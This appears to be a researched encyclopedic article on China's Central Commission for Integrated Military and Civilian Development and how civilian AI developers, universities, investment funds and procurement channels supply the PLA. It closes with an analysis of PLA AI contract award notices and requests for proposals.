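# China's Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development and dual-use AI

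## What the Commission is, why it was created and what became of it

The Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development (中央军民融合发展委员会), also translated as the Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission, is a Chinese Communist Party body. It steers military-civil fusion, the policy of joining civilian and defence technology, money, people and facilities so that each sector serves the other. The Party's Politburo set up the Commission in January 2017, with Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, as its head.

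Artificial intelligence (AI) is only one of the fields that fusion covers, but it suits the policy well because most AI techniques are dual-use, with both civilian and military uses, and civilian companies and universities develop many of them. The Commission is therefore an obvious starting point for studying how civilian AI reaches the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Most public information about the Commission dates from its first two years, when state media reported four plenary meetings.

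### From defence conversion to a national strategy

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described fusion in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) as a drive to break down barriers between the civilian economy and the defence industrial base and to link them more closely. Defence firms are meant to adapt military technology for civilian use, and civilian firms are meant to supply the armed forces.

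Defence conversion, in which arms makers produce for the civilian market, dates from Deng Xiaoping's reforms, which began in 1978. Deng believed that a country's military strength rested on its economy, as Lafferty notes in *Civil-Military Integration and PLA Reforms*, a chapter published by the US National Defense University Press. Chinese planners began trying to bring civilian technology, talent and capital into the defence sector in the 1990s, after the first Gulf War persuaded them that technology decides wars. This went more slowly than defence conversion. The present Chinese term, *junmin ronghe*, became standard after the Party used it in the report of its 17th Congress in 2007. Translators render it as either "civil-military integration" or "military-civil fusion", so older and newer English sources often use different names for the same policy.

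Money was part of the motive. Chinese analysts cited by Lafferty estimate that a first-generation fighter aircraft cost under 500,000 yuan to develop and a fourth-generation one 10 to 40 billion. China's leaders did not want to pay for this by squeezing the economy, a mistake that many of them blamed for the fall of the Soviet Union. Sharing resources with the civilian sector looked cheaper, and also unavoidable, because new technology increasingly started there. Chinese analysts regularly claim that over 80 per cent of the technologies in leading militaries' equipment are dual-use, though Lafferty gives no count to support this. The national AI plan of July 2017 applied the same reasoning to AI.

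In March 2015 Xi told PLA delegates to the national legislature that fusion would become a "national strategy", and the Politburo ratified the decision a year later. A statement from the Commission's March 2018 meeting, in Xinhua's *Xi stresses military-civilian integration in new era* (2018), instead attributes the upgrade to the 18th Party Congress, which met in 2012. The 2015 date has better support. Lafferty gives it, and *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (Martinson, 2026) traces the upgrade to a speech of 12 March 2015. That year Xi also said that fusion was moving from an "initial" to a "deep" phase, and he complained that officials were not pursuing it intensely enough.

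### The coordination problem

Many organisations were already working on military-civil fusion by then, but none could direct the others. The highest government office devoted solely to the subject was a department inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Lafferty finds the department had no discernible ability to set or enforce policy. The research institutions it was supposed to bring together answered to agencies that outranked it, so in practice it passed on information and made introductions.

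In 2010 the State Council, China's cabinet, and the Central Military Commission, the party and state body that commands the armed forces, issued a joint directive on weapons research and production. It remained the most authoritative guideline through 2015. Its addressees included every provincial government, the ministries, the People's Armed Police, all the PLA's services and branches, and its leading academies. The directive required "relevant departments" to coordinate according to a division of responsibilities that it did not specify. According to one analysis that Lafferty cites, at least 20 institutions ended up sharing overall management.

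Two years later the government set up a coordinating group. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led it, and senior officials from 23 military and civilian departments sat on it. At its annual meetings, members typically described what their own departments were doing. Because they were all at the same level of the hierarchy, no member could overrule another, and the group had no way to settle disputes.

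A year-long investigation sponsored by the Chinese Academy of Engineering in 2012–2013 found that individual industries and departments were following their own conflicting fusion strategies. Other Chinese analysts complained of duplicated research, redundant investment and a "huge amount of waste". Critics also said that lower-level officials waited for instructions from above or put local interests first, and that some counted any contact between soldiers and civilians as successful fusion.

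Chinese officials mostly blamed poor understanding and weak "top-level design", meaning planning from the centre. Lafferty also blames misaligned incentives, since a company or local government may have little to gain from cooperating. A powerful central body can break a deadlock between ministries, but its rank alone does not give a provincial official or a factory manager a reason to cooperate. Lafferty, writing about a year after the Commission started work, expected it to help agencies cooperate but warned that the incentive problem remained.

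### The body set up in January 2017

The Politburo decided on 22 January 2017 to create the Commission. According to Xinhua's *Xi to head central commission for integrated military, civilian development* (2017), it was to be the central agency for "decision-making, deliberation and coordination of major issues" in integrated military and civilian development. It reports to the Politburo and to the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group of leaders at the top of the Party. Xinhua mentioned no budget or role in buying equipment, and the Commission's strength came from the rank of its members.

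That rank was exceptional. Xi chaired the commission, and his three deputies, Premier Li Keqiang, Liu Yunshan and Zhang Gaoli, all sat on the Standing Committee. The members included Xu Qiliang and Fan Changlong, the two vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission. State television footage of the first meeting also showed Vice-Premier Ma Kai, the law-enforcement chief Meng Jianzhu and Xi's close aide Li Zhanshu, as the Indian research centre CCAS records in *Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development*. The 2012 group had brought together officials of equal standing, whereas the commission placed the leaders responsible for the economy, internal security and the armed forces under a chairman who outranked them all.

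Zhang Gaoli also took charge of the Commission's general office, which handles its day-to-day business. The post normally goes to a lower-grade official. Xu Guangyu, a former vice-president of a PLA institute, told the press that Zhang suited the post because he oversaw the economy. CCAS reports that analysts thought only a senior figure could reconcile the military and industrial interests involved.

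The office's internal structure is less certain. Unofficial listings show a secretariat that also handles personnel, bureaus for strategic planning, coordination, and policy and regulation, and an attached centre for promoting fusion. According to the same listings, the office absorbed the state planning agency's defence-coordination department in 2017, and the agency re-created that department in early 2019. If this is right, the office had to share this work within about two years of taking it over.

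Every province set up its own fusion commission, and these commissions created offices to carry out their directives, as Martinson describes. This extended the chain of Party bodies from the centre to the places where companies, universities and garrisons are, but it also added about 30 organisations to coordinate.

### Four reported meetings

The first plenary, on 20 June 2017, dealt mainly with the Commission's own organisation. In *Call to merge civil and military work*, Zhao (2017) reported that members adopted working rules for the Commission and its office, a plan for the near future, and guidelines for setting up local departments. Xi promised to open more of the defence sector to private enterprises and to break "vested interests". Zhao added that state-owned contractors still dominated research, development and production for the PLA. Xi named broad priority areas: infrastructure,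 defence science and industry, equipment procurement, training, outsourced support for the armed forces, and mobilisation (CGTN, *China names key areas of military-civilian integration*, 2017).

At a more substantive meeting on 22 September 2017, the Commission approved a plan for the defence industry up to 2020, guidelines on military logistics, a draft regulation on managing economic projects closely tied to national defence, and guidelines on fusion in defence science, technology and industry. The statement in Xinhua's *Xi stresses integrated military, civilian development* (2017) called for fair competition in the defence industry and for the military to stop running a closed logistics system.

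On 2 March 2018 the Commission adopted a general guideline on fusion, a work plan for the year, and a plan for "innovation demonstration zones" with a list of chosen places. The zones were to test new institutional arrangements and find ways around the obstacles that had held fusion back. Xinhua reported that the Commission also wanted to reform equipment procurement, military pricing and taxation. All three matter in practice to any private company that wants to sell to the PLA.

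At its meeting on 15 October 2018, the Commission adopted opinions on strengthening the legal basis of fusion and called for legislation to cover all the main areas of fusion as soon as possible. It also asked for competitive purchasing, fewer approvals and lower entry barriers for civilian firms. Xinhua (2018) named Wang Huning and Han Zheng as deputy heads, so the leadership had changed with the Party Congress of October 2017. The meeting was the Commission's fourth, but Xinhua called it the "second meeting" because the count restarted under the new Central Committee.

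In October 2017 the Commission acted as a regulator, issuing a notice that barred "social organisations", roughly China's registered associations and non-profits, from using "integrated military and civilian development" in their names. Words such as "ministry", "bureau" and "institute" needed approval because they might suggest an official body. The notice, summarised in Xinhua's *China further regulates military-civilian integration* (2017), also forbade anyone in the field to designate an intermediary for matchmaking, consulting, technology incubation or investment. The fusion label had presumably become useful to outside groups, and the Commission wanted to control who used it.

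The Commission's office did some promotion itself. A call for exhibits, *关于征集“第四届军民融合发展高技术装备成果展览暨论坛活动”参展项目的通知*, lists the office first among eight organisers of a high-technology equipment exhibition planned for September 2018 in Beijing. The others included the Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the national federation of private business. The organisers offered private firms, universities and research institutes space to show products that might meet the PLA's needs. The three themes were advanced materials, advanced manufacturing and new energy.

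The press summaries of the four meetings do not mention artificial intelligence. The closest reference is advice from September 2017 to use cloud computing, big data and the Internet of Things in military logistics. The omission is only weak evidence that the Commission ignored AI, because Xinhua's summaries leave things out. Martinson gives the example of a 2013 Politburo session on maritime policy. Xinhua's summary did not mention the navy, but a full text that Xiamen University put online by mistake showed Xi calling for faster naval modernisation. Still, these reports are not evidence that the Commission made any decision on AI.

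State media had reported no further plenary by mid-2020, and neither Cheung's 2023 study, discussed below, nor Martinson's 2026 article records one. The Commission may have met without public notice. Trivium China's *Top policymaking body goes underground* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a Party research institute disclosed that the Central Commission for Comprehensively Deepening Reform had met 29 times between the 2017 and 2022 Party congresses, though only 27 meetings had been made public.

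### The change of wording

The Commission and military-civil fusion dropped out of the news at about the same time. Cheung (2023), who directs the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, writes in *National Strategic Integration* that the government promoted fusion in the mid-2010s with policy documents, trade fairs and open research. The premier's annual work report included the theme from 2014 to 2019. Martinson believes that Xi also last used the term in public in 2019.

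The Five-Year Plans show the same break. The 13th plan, of 2016, had a subsection on fusion. Martinson finds no mention of the term in the outlines of the 14th plan, of March 2021, or the 15th, issued on 13 March 2026, though elsewhere in the article he says more loosely that the two documents make "little or no reference" to it. Provincial plans changed as well. Shandong's went from a whole section on fusion to a single mention, in the name of a demonstration zone. According to The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024), listed firms have also begun to obscure the name of a state investment fund that backs makers of dual-use products.

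Cheung and Martinson give the same reason, that foreign criticism, above all the American campaign against fusion, had made the phrase damaging to use. The timing and some of the details fit this explanation. A laboratory that a civilian research centre in Qingdao shared with the PLA Navy Submarine Academy dropped "military-civil fusion" from its name but, by Martinson's account, continued the same kind of work. Guangdong's plan for 2021–2025 has no substantial passage on fusion, but an appendix lists a forthcoming provincial plan for the "deep development" of fusion.

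There is no direct proof of the motive. Cheung writes that the authorities censored the term in 2019, but he cites no order, and some officials kept using it that year. The Central Committee's Fourth Plenum, held in October 2019, still called for faster progress on fusion, as Liu notes in *全面理解和把握习近平关于推动军民融合深度发展重要论述*, a Chinese study of Xi's statements on the subject. The Party Charter also kept the fusion strategy after its 2022 revision, which is hard to reconcile with the Party having abandoned the policy. Concealment is the better explanation, though it does not establish how vigorously officials have pursued the policy since.

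In public, the broader phrase "integrated national strategic system and capabilities" (一体化国家战略体系和能力) has largely replaced "military-civil fusion". According to Cheung, Xi first used the newer phrase in 2017 at a meeting of the Commission and repeated it at the Party Congress that autumn, so he did not coin it as a disguise after the trouble began. Both phrases were in use for some years, and both appeared in the official theme of the 2018 exhibition.

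Cheung counted articles containing the newer phrase in four major outlets (People's Daily, Xinhua, Liberation Army Daily and Science and Technology Daily) and on the defence ministry's website. There were fewer than 20 a year on average from 2017 to 2021, but 127 in the first nine months of 2023, after Xi used the phrase at the Party Congress in October 2022 and again before military delegates in March 2023. The old term had already faded by 2020, so official media had no prominent replacement for two or three years. The counts closely follow Xi's speeches, but they do not show why the earlier term faded.

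The newer phrase also covers more. Cheung quotes researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, who define the "capabilities" in it as the ability to organise, coordinate and use strategic resources, power and means for national goals. Xi's six priorities of March 2023 included joint innovation, emerging technologies, the defence industrial base, strategic reserves, closer coordination of economic and defence planning, and the PLA's goals for 2027. Cheung treats fusion as one component of this project. He links the project's technology priorities to AI by citing the 14th Five-Year Plan, which lists AI among the fields for new national laboratories.

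### The Commission today

The Commission continued to exist after publicity about it faded. Cheung quotes He Kun, a military-civil fusion specialist at the PLA's National Defense University, who wrote in May 2023 that the Commission was responsible for the "top-level design" of the integrated national strategic system and for supervising its implementation. Cheung calls this a rare description, and outsiders rely on it for much of what they can say about the Commission's current role.

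The Party has also had a Central Science and Technology Commission since March 2023. Cheung expects the two commissions to work alongside each other and thinks they are "most likely" the principal agencies in charge of the new system. He cites no document that divides the work between them. This gap matters for AI because either commission could plausibly decide to steer civilian research towards military needs.

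The Commission's central office and related provincial bodies are easier to trace than the Commission itself. Martinson found references to the central office as late as 2022, a Shandong fusion commission still operating in 2025, a working fusion office in Hainan, and a Fujian fusion office on the provincial government's list of organisations. According to unofficial listings, Shao Xinyu took over the daily running of the central office in April 2025, with the rank of minister. The listings differ on whether he is its director or its executive deputy director.

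## How civilian AI is meant to reach the Chinese military

### Why the PLA looks to civilian developers

The PLA calls the kind of war it is preparing for "intelligentized warfare". *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Bitzinger, Evron and Yang, 2021) defines this as the military use of AI and the technologies that support it, such as cloud computing, big-data analytics, quantum computing and autonomous systems. The PLA's earlier concept, "informationized warfare", mainly meant using better surveillance and communications to make existing forces more effective.

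Official interest in AI has grown quickly. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from the PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission. The number about AI rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025. In these articles, AI sorts sensor data and drafts options, while a human commander makes the final decision. The number that explicitly reserve that decision for the commander rose from 45 to 153 over the same period. Lim counted keywords, so the figures measure what the PLA's leadership wants to discuss in print, not what its units have in service.

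PLA purchase notices show the military buying language and vision models, autonomous vehicles, combat simulators, logistics systems and data-processing software, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Civilian customers buy versions of most of these too.

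Chinese strategists accept that the armed forces cannot develop all the technology they need themselves. Chinese researchers cited by Lafferty claim that equipment used in the first Gulf War drew on over 1,000 categories of industrial technology, compared with about 160 in the Second World War. Few military research systems could cover that range.

China's leading civilian AI developers are large internet and software companies. The government has appointed several of them to a "national team" and given each a field: autonomous vehicles for Baidu, smart cities for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and speech for iFlytek. None of these fields is military, but the companies are supposed to share tools through open platforms, and CNAS points out that military users can use these like anyone else.

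### Instructions from the centre

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 set the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to Lafferty, the plan also explicitly promoted military-civil fusion, so that national defence could use advances made by companies and civilian researchers. A plan for fusion in science and technology followed in August. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) told a US congressional advisory panel that this second plan gave priority to intelligent unmanned systems, quantum computing and communications, and brain-inspired intelligence.

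Late in 2017 the State Council issued opinions on fusion in the defence industry that called for policies to support "social investment", meaning capital from outside the state budget, and for more channels of investment and finance. Kania, citing an accompanying official explanation from SASTIND, the agency that regulates the defence industry, says the problems the government was trying to fix included too little room for new entrants and too little sharing of resources. Private firms still needed licences to work on weapons.

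These opinions are the closest documented link between the Commission and the channel. They were probably the public version of the guidelines the Commission approved in September 2017, since they appeared within about three months of them, on the same subject and under almost the same title. No comparable documents connect the Commission to the AI plan, which came out a month after the Commission's first plenary. The 2018 fusion strategy outline, apparently the guideline the Commission adopted that March, might cover AI in more detail, but the authorities have never published it in full.

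The 2021 Five-Year Plan calls for stronger joint military and civilian planning in fields including AI, though it does not use the word "fusion".

None of these documents compels a company to take part in fusion, and CNAS found no Chinese statute that does. The National Security Law of 2015 gives companies a duty to safeguard national security, which officials could stretch to cover technical help, but it does not mention handing technology to the PLA. The national legislature put a law to promote fusion on its agenda in 2012 and had a draft of a fusion development law in 2018, but both efforts stalled. As a result, companies still lack clear rules on who owns the intellectual property when they work with defence organisations.

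The Party can pressure a company without a law, but companies have ways of resisting. When internet regulators asked the ride-hailing firm Didi for user data, Didi eventually supplied it as paper printouts. CNAS argues that coercion might extract a particular invention but cannot sustain cooperation among the thousands of suppliers that a modern weapon requires. Most fusion policy therefore relies on incentives such as research money, investment and the chance to sell.

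### Universities and joint institutions

Universities are the oldest route by which research reaches the armed forces. The most important are the Seven Sons of National Defence: Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees all seven. They are public universities with civilian students and laboratories, but they also invest heavily in defence research and have worked with the PLA for decades.

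Their AI work for the PLA goes well beyond basic science. McFaul and colleagues list a Harbin Engineering contract for software that helps a swarm of underwater vehicles reorganise its mission while keeping formation. Northwestern Polytechnical, which hosts a national research centre for drones, won a contract for a decision and control system that combines human and machine inputs. For these universities, fusion mostly extends an existing relationship, since they already know how the PLA buys things and have its trust.

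The policy aims to bring in universities without a history of military work. According to CNAS, several hundred Chinese universities had some military role by 2021, such as taking defence money, teaching military students or running defence laboratories. In a study of US research ties with designated Chinese defence laboratories, CRSI (2026) warns that many laboratories without that designation also run classified programmes or work with the PLA.

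Tsinghua University in Beijing, which the Ministry of Education oversees, has a military-civil fusion laboratory and has received military funding for AI research. In a 2018 article, translated the same year in CNAS's *Tsinghua's Approach to Military-Civil Fusion in Artificial Intelligence*, the university's vice-president You Zheng described a project on AI for combat operations in which humans and machines cooperate. The project received more than 100 million yuan (then about $15 million) from a fund for frontier defence research under the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission. That commission is a military body, separate from the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission. You Zheng wrote the article to advertise Tsinghua's commitment to fusion, so he had reason to stress its military ties, but he names the project and its funder.

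Kania describes several other joint institutions:

- The local government in Tianjin set up an AI Military-Civil Fusion Innovation Centre, associated with the National Supercomputing Centre there. It has a partnership with the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, and a maker of underwater robots has joined as a commercial partner.
- The Academy of Military Sciences runs its own institute for defence innovation, with research centres for AI and for unmanned systems. It has recruited a growing number of civilians.
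- The science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission created a "rapid response small group" in Shenzhen in 2017 to find commercial technology for the PLA, much as the Defense Innovation Unit does for the Pentagon. It later opened branches in Dalian, Chongqing and Shaanxi. It publishes calls for solutions, runs competitions and has supported work on drone swarms, usually with short deadlines.

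The PLA also uses contests to meet developers. The army has held trials of unmanned ground vehicles since 2016, and the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, sponsored a contest in recognising objects in images, which could help automate targeting. Baidu and iFlytek helped organise a machine-reading contest aimed at military intelligence work. Contests let small companies cheaply show their products to officers they would otherwise never meet.

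Kania does not describe the Commission as founding, funding or running any of these institutions. The bodies known to oversee them are the Central Military Commission, the PLA's academy, ministries and local governments. She finds it hard to tell how well these organisations coordinate or what the partnerships have produced. Agreements and new centres show that two sides intend to cooperate, but many of those announced have no published results.

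The largest AI companies also have a commercial reason for caution. CNAS notes that visible military work can become a liability for firms with customers and ambitions abroad. Still, Baidu has had a joint laboratory with CETC, the state-owned defence electronics group. The laboratory reportedly worked on AI for command and control.

### Investment funds

Government guidance funds use public money to attract private capital to industries the state favours. The Ministry of Finance set up a National Military-Civil Fusion Industry Investment Fund to steer investment towards central priorities, and provinces from Guangdong to Heilongjiang launched their own funds. In principle, such a fund can finance a young AI company in the years before its first military sale.

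The published figures for fusion funds are mostly targets. In a CNAS paper, Kania and Lorand Laskai counted over 35 funds established since 2015, with an expected total of 447 billion yuan ($68.5 billion) over several years. In her 2023 testimony, Kania gave a much lower figure of "tens of billions" of yuan dedicated to fusion between about 2016 and 2020, including one fund with 30.2 billion yuan in its initial round. She did not explain the gap. Neither figure is a total of money paid in, and Kania warns that the sums announced may not match the sums invested.

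The CNAS paper gives reasons to expect a large shortfall. Some funds have not spent all they raised, and some may have claimed more than they raised. The paper also leaves open whether some of the money went back to the state-owned defence groups. If so, the funds strengthened the companies that private AI firms have to compete with.

### Licences, tenders and awards

A company with a suitable product must next qualify as a military supplier. A firm that wants to develop or produce advanced weapons needs a Weapons and Equipment Research and Production Certificate, which about 1,000 private enterprises held in 2016. Many projects also require a separate qualification as an equipment manufacturer, which about 2,300 private companies held in 2018. The two figures are for different qualifications, so they do not show growth between 2016 and 2018.

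The full set used to consist of four certificates. A Beijing law firm quoted by Kania complained of high entry barriers, overlapping authorities, slow applications and the cost of keeping the certificates. Delay is especially harmful in AI, where a product may be out of date before the paperwork is finished. The government later cut the number of certificates to three and tried to simplify the process. It also issued plans in 2018 and 2019 to remove conflicts between military and civilian technical standards, which can force a company to redesign a product for the PLA.

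In 2021, CNAS reported that firms with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau, could not obtain the licences needed for military work. This excluded many of China's best-known technology companies because they had raised money abroad, although officials could perhaps make exceptions. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 delisted in the United States and relisted in China, apparently to prove its loyalty.

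Before a company qualifies, secrecy can prevent it from seeing the requirements it would have to design for. Once it qualifies and holds secrets, it must follow strict confidentiality rules. Bitzinger and colleagues conclude that the secrecy system has deterred civilian firms from participating. The state has allowed some openness to attract them, but it usually puts security first when economic and security interests conflict.

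In January 2015 the PLA opened an online tender site, the All-Army Weapons and Equipment Procurement Information Network, to deal with part of this problem. The site, now run by the Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission, was the first authorised central source of PLA procurement notices. Lafferty reports that the PLA put more than 1,000 projects out to competitive bidding in both 2016 and 2017 and hoped to double that number by 2020. The Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development did not create this site, the main public route into the military market, which opened two years before the Commission was established, but the Commission's later meetings called for more competition and fewer approvals.

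In a public tender, a PLA unit publishes what it wants, companies bid, and the unit later publishes a notice naming the winner. The contracts are mostly small. McFaul and colleagues think companies bid partly because a supplier that performs well can get access to contracts that the PLA awards by invitation or without competition. Such contracts can bring higher margins than civilian sales, and registered suppliers may also receive subsidies. A start-up therefore has to pay for licences and complete a series of small jobs before it can get the more profitable work.

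The state-owned defence groups have a large head start in selling to the PLA. Historically, only they could compete to supply most major weapons, which the PLA usually bought from a single chosen supplier. Officers also had long-standing relationships with the groups, and CNAS suggests that graft sometimes helped the groups keep business even when a private company had a better product. The authorities issued new integrity rules for the military industry in July 2022 and began a joint inspection, which suggests that they still saw corruption as a problem. McFaul and colleagues found in 2025 that barriers to new suppliers remained high and that the state groups were still sheltered from competition, especially in major weapons.

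The effect was small, at least until the end of the 2010s. Chinese experts cited by CNAS estimated that 2 per cent of private high-tech enterprises did defence work in 2019, mainly in supporting roles, up from less than 1 per cent in 2010. Kania thinks participation has grown since then, but calls her evidence anecdotal and incomplete. The percentage may also understate the effect, since a few capable suppliers can matter more than hundreds of minor ones.

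### Sichuan Tengden and the TB-001

The drone maker Sichuan Tengden has gone through most of this channel. It was founded in 2016 by a former deputy director of the Chengdu Aircraft Design Research Institute, part of the state aviation group AVIC, where he had helped design the J-10 and FC-1 fighters. Tengden soon received large investments from the governments of Fujian and Guangxi, and it signed cooperation agreements with defence organisations. It also earned the "Little Giant" label, which the government gives to promising specialised firms.

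Tengden then sold the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases of a company outside the state-owned groups supplying the PLA with a complete military system, and they present Tengden as an example of what Beijing wants from fusion. The company won six AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024.

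The account does not cover how Tengden obtained its licences or whether it won the Rocket Force sale in an open tender. Private firms most often get stuck at these two stages. The founder's career may have made both easier, since he knew the military customer and the approval system from the inside. Few founders of AI start-ups have that advantage. Tengden also relied on provincial governments for capital, so it was private mainly in that it did not describe itself as state-owned. The account does not mention the Commission.

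The TB-001 is not a clear case of civilian AI entering the armed forces either. An experienced military designer left a state institute and built the military aircraft at a new company, so the technology could have come largely from the defence sector. Ordinary consumer products may sometimes reach the military more directly. The PLA's Eastern Theatre Command has reportedly used a small ground robot made by the drone company DJI in urban-warfare training. FPRI's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) treats China's civilian drone industry as a possible source of future military technology, especially batteries, since advances made for commercial customers would let a military drone fly farther or carry more.

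## What the contract records show, and whether fusion works

### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

Tengden is only one supplier, and an unusual one. PLA procurement notices give a broader view because they often list the winner and the price. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related purchases from January 2023 to December 2024, which they believe is the largest set in any public study. Their definition covers anything that might help the PLA develop or use AI or autonomous machines, including drones, chips and data collection. They sorted the notices with keyword searches and an OpenAI language model, and a person decided the cases where the two results differed.

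In all, 3,789 organisations appeared as bidders and 1,560 won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations and found 338 organisations with two or more contracts. Of these, 243 were what CSET calls nontraditional vendors, companies that do not themselves report state ownership. The rest were research institutions and state-owned companies, including the big defence groups.

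| | State-owned companies | Nontraditional vendors | Research institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 40 | 243 | 55 |
| Contracts won | about 410 | 764 | 423 |
| Recorded value | $242.9 million | $100.8 million | $43.4 million |
| Average contract | $747,340 | $170,048 | $161,438 |
| Contracts with no published value | 21% | 22% | 36% |

The figure of 40 state-owned companies comes from subtracting the other two groups from the total of 338. Their number of contracts is calculated from the total value, the average value and the share of contracts with missing values.

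Nontraditional vendors won the most contracts but received only 26 per cent of the three groups' recorded contract value, compared with 63 per cent for state-owned companies. Over the two years, the average state-owned company won about $6 million in contracts and the average nontraditional vendor about $415,000.

More than half of the state-owned companies' contract money went to their own research institutes, which won 121 contracts worth $132.9 million. That is more than the combined value of all 764 nontraditional contracts. One of the institutes, CETC's Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering, won a $5.1 million contract for a system to gather and use large amounts of data. CETC as a whole won 90 contracts, more than any other state-owned company. Eleven of the 15 organisations with the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties.

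iFlytek Digital, a speech and data company, won 20 contracts, the most of any nontraditional vendor. The drone maker Chengdu JOUAV won 12, mostly for drones and related equipment. PIESAT, which makes software for satellite data, won $572,622 for a data-analysis and AI system and $222,111 for a drone training simulator. Most nontraditional vendors are much smaller than these listed companies. At least 208 of the 243 have less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum that shareholders have committed to invest.

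The 26 per cent share excludes the roughly 1,200 organisations that won only one contract, which CSET did not classify. Notices with published prices total $535.5 million, so about $148 million went to suppliers outside the three groups. Nontraditional vendors' share of that total could therefore range from 19 per cent, if none of those suppliers were nontraditional, to 47 per cent, if all of them were.

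### Universities outside the old defence network

Research institutions with long-standing defence ties won almost half of the 423 research contracts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92, worth $19.8 million, and the Seven Sons of National Defence won 114, including 33 for Northwestern Polytechnical University. McFaul and colleagues count 224 contracts for all other research institutions, although subtracting these two groups from the total leaves 217. Most of the other institutions are civilian universities, which answer to the education ministry, a local government or another agency outside the security system.

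Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. Both universities already had agreements with state-owned defence groups. Some of the other winners had few known military ties. McFaul and colleagues checked the 51 universities with two or more contracts against the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's tracker, which rates Chinese universities by their defence links. The institute rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and did not list the other eight.

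East China Normal University, rated low, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. Beijing University of Technology, which is not in the tracker, won three, one of them for a prototype that lets a swarm navigate together. These applied military projects are good evidence that the PLA buys AI research outside its usual institutions, partly because it is easier to establish who supervises a university than who owns a company. They are weaker evidence of a recent change, since many universities already had some military role by 2021 and a low rating may only mean that nobody had noticed the link.

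### What the notices leave out

The notices exclude classified contracts, so the study almost certainly underestimates what the PLA buys. The omission probably also affects suppliers' shares, because the most sensitive work tends to go to suppliers the PLA already trusts. Just over a quarter of the public notices give no price. This affects research institutions most, and their total would be noticeably higher if their unpriced contracts were of average value.

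The evidence on ownership is also weak, because CSET relied on what companies say about themselves. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. A nontraditional vendor is therefore not necessarily private. Tengden, for example, has provincial investors.

Winning an AI-related contract also does not prove that a vendor develops AI. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, used more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records to trace a network of 374 organisations involved in supplying American chips. The network included shell companies and commercial intermediaries as well as PLA units, universities and state-owned enterprises. A company that resells servers can help the PLA a good deal, but it is not the kind of innovative civilian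 firm that fusion policy is supposed to bring in.

McFaul and colleagues also compared how often each group won the contracts it bid for. Nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent (764 of 1,254), research institutions 61 per cent and state-owned companies 63 per cent. The researchers take the similar rates as a challenge to the idea that state-owned companies face little competition, at least for contracts of this kind.

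The comparison is weaker than it looks. Each notice lists at most the three most competitive bids, so lower-ranked bids are not recorded. The rates also exclude organisations that won fewer than two contracts, including more than 2,000 bidders that won nothing. If most of these bidders were small private companies, the true success rate for such companies would be much lower. Similar rates also do not mean that the groups compete for the same work, since the average state contract is over four times as large.

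To measure growth, McFaul and colleagues compare May to December in each year, because some notices from early 2023 are missing. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20 per cent, not the 16 per cent they print. The recorded value rose by 12.5 per cent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million, but two partial years are too few to establish a trend in either.

### What the PLA asks for

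Award notices identify suppliers but usually contain little detail about the product. Requests for proposals, in which the PLA tells companies what it wants, are more informative. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests from the same two years, concentrating on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting.

One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others sought algorithms to identify and track objects in the ocean from sonar data, tools to detect and jam satellite signals, and software to forecast political unrest from news and social media. Probasco and colleagues were surprised by how openly the PLA described these sensitive needs. They think it did so partly to reach commercial companies it would not otherwise find, which fits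 the aims of fusion.

Most budgets were small, and many requests set a deadline of three to six months. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues interpret many of the requests as trials, in which the PLA tests many ideas cheaply and expects some to fail. This could explain why nontraditional vendors win many contracts but little money: they may be getting the experiments, while production and integration stay with the state-owned defence groups. We can't confirm this from the records, because the two studies did not match requests to awards or follow projects after delivery.

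Many requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes new start-ups, even though much of the recent progress in AI has come from young companies.

The PLA can still use a young company's model without hiring the company. DeepSeek was founded only in 2023, but Probasco and colleagues found requests to deploy its models. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published in April 2026, also cites requests for models from Alibaba and iFlytek, drones from DJI and robot dogs from Unitree. It describes the PLA as "actively adopting" commercial language models. The requests support the more cautious claim that the PLA wants these models and is trying to buy systems that run them.

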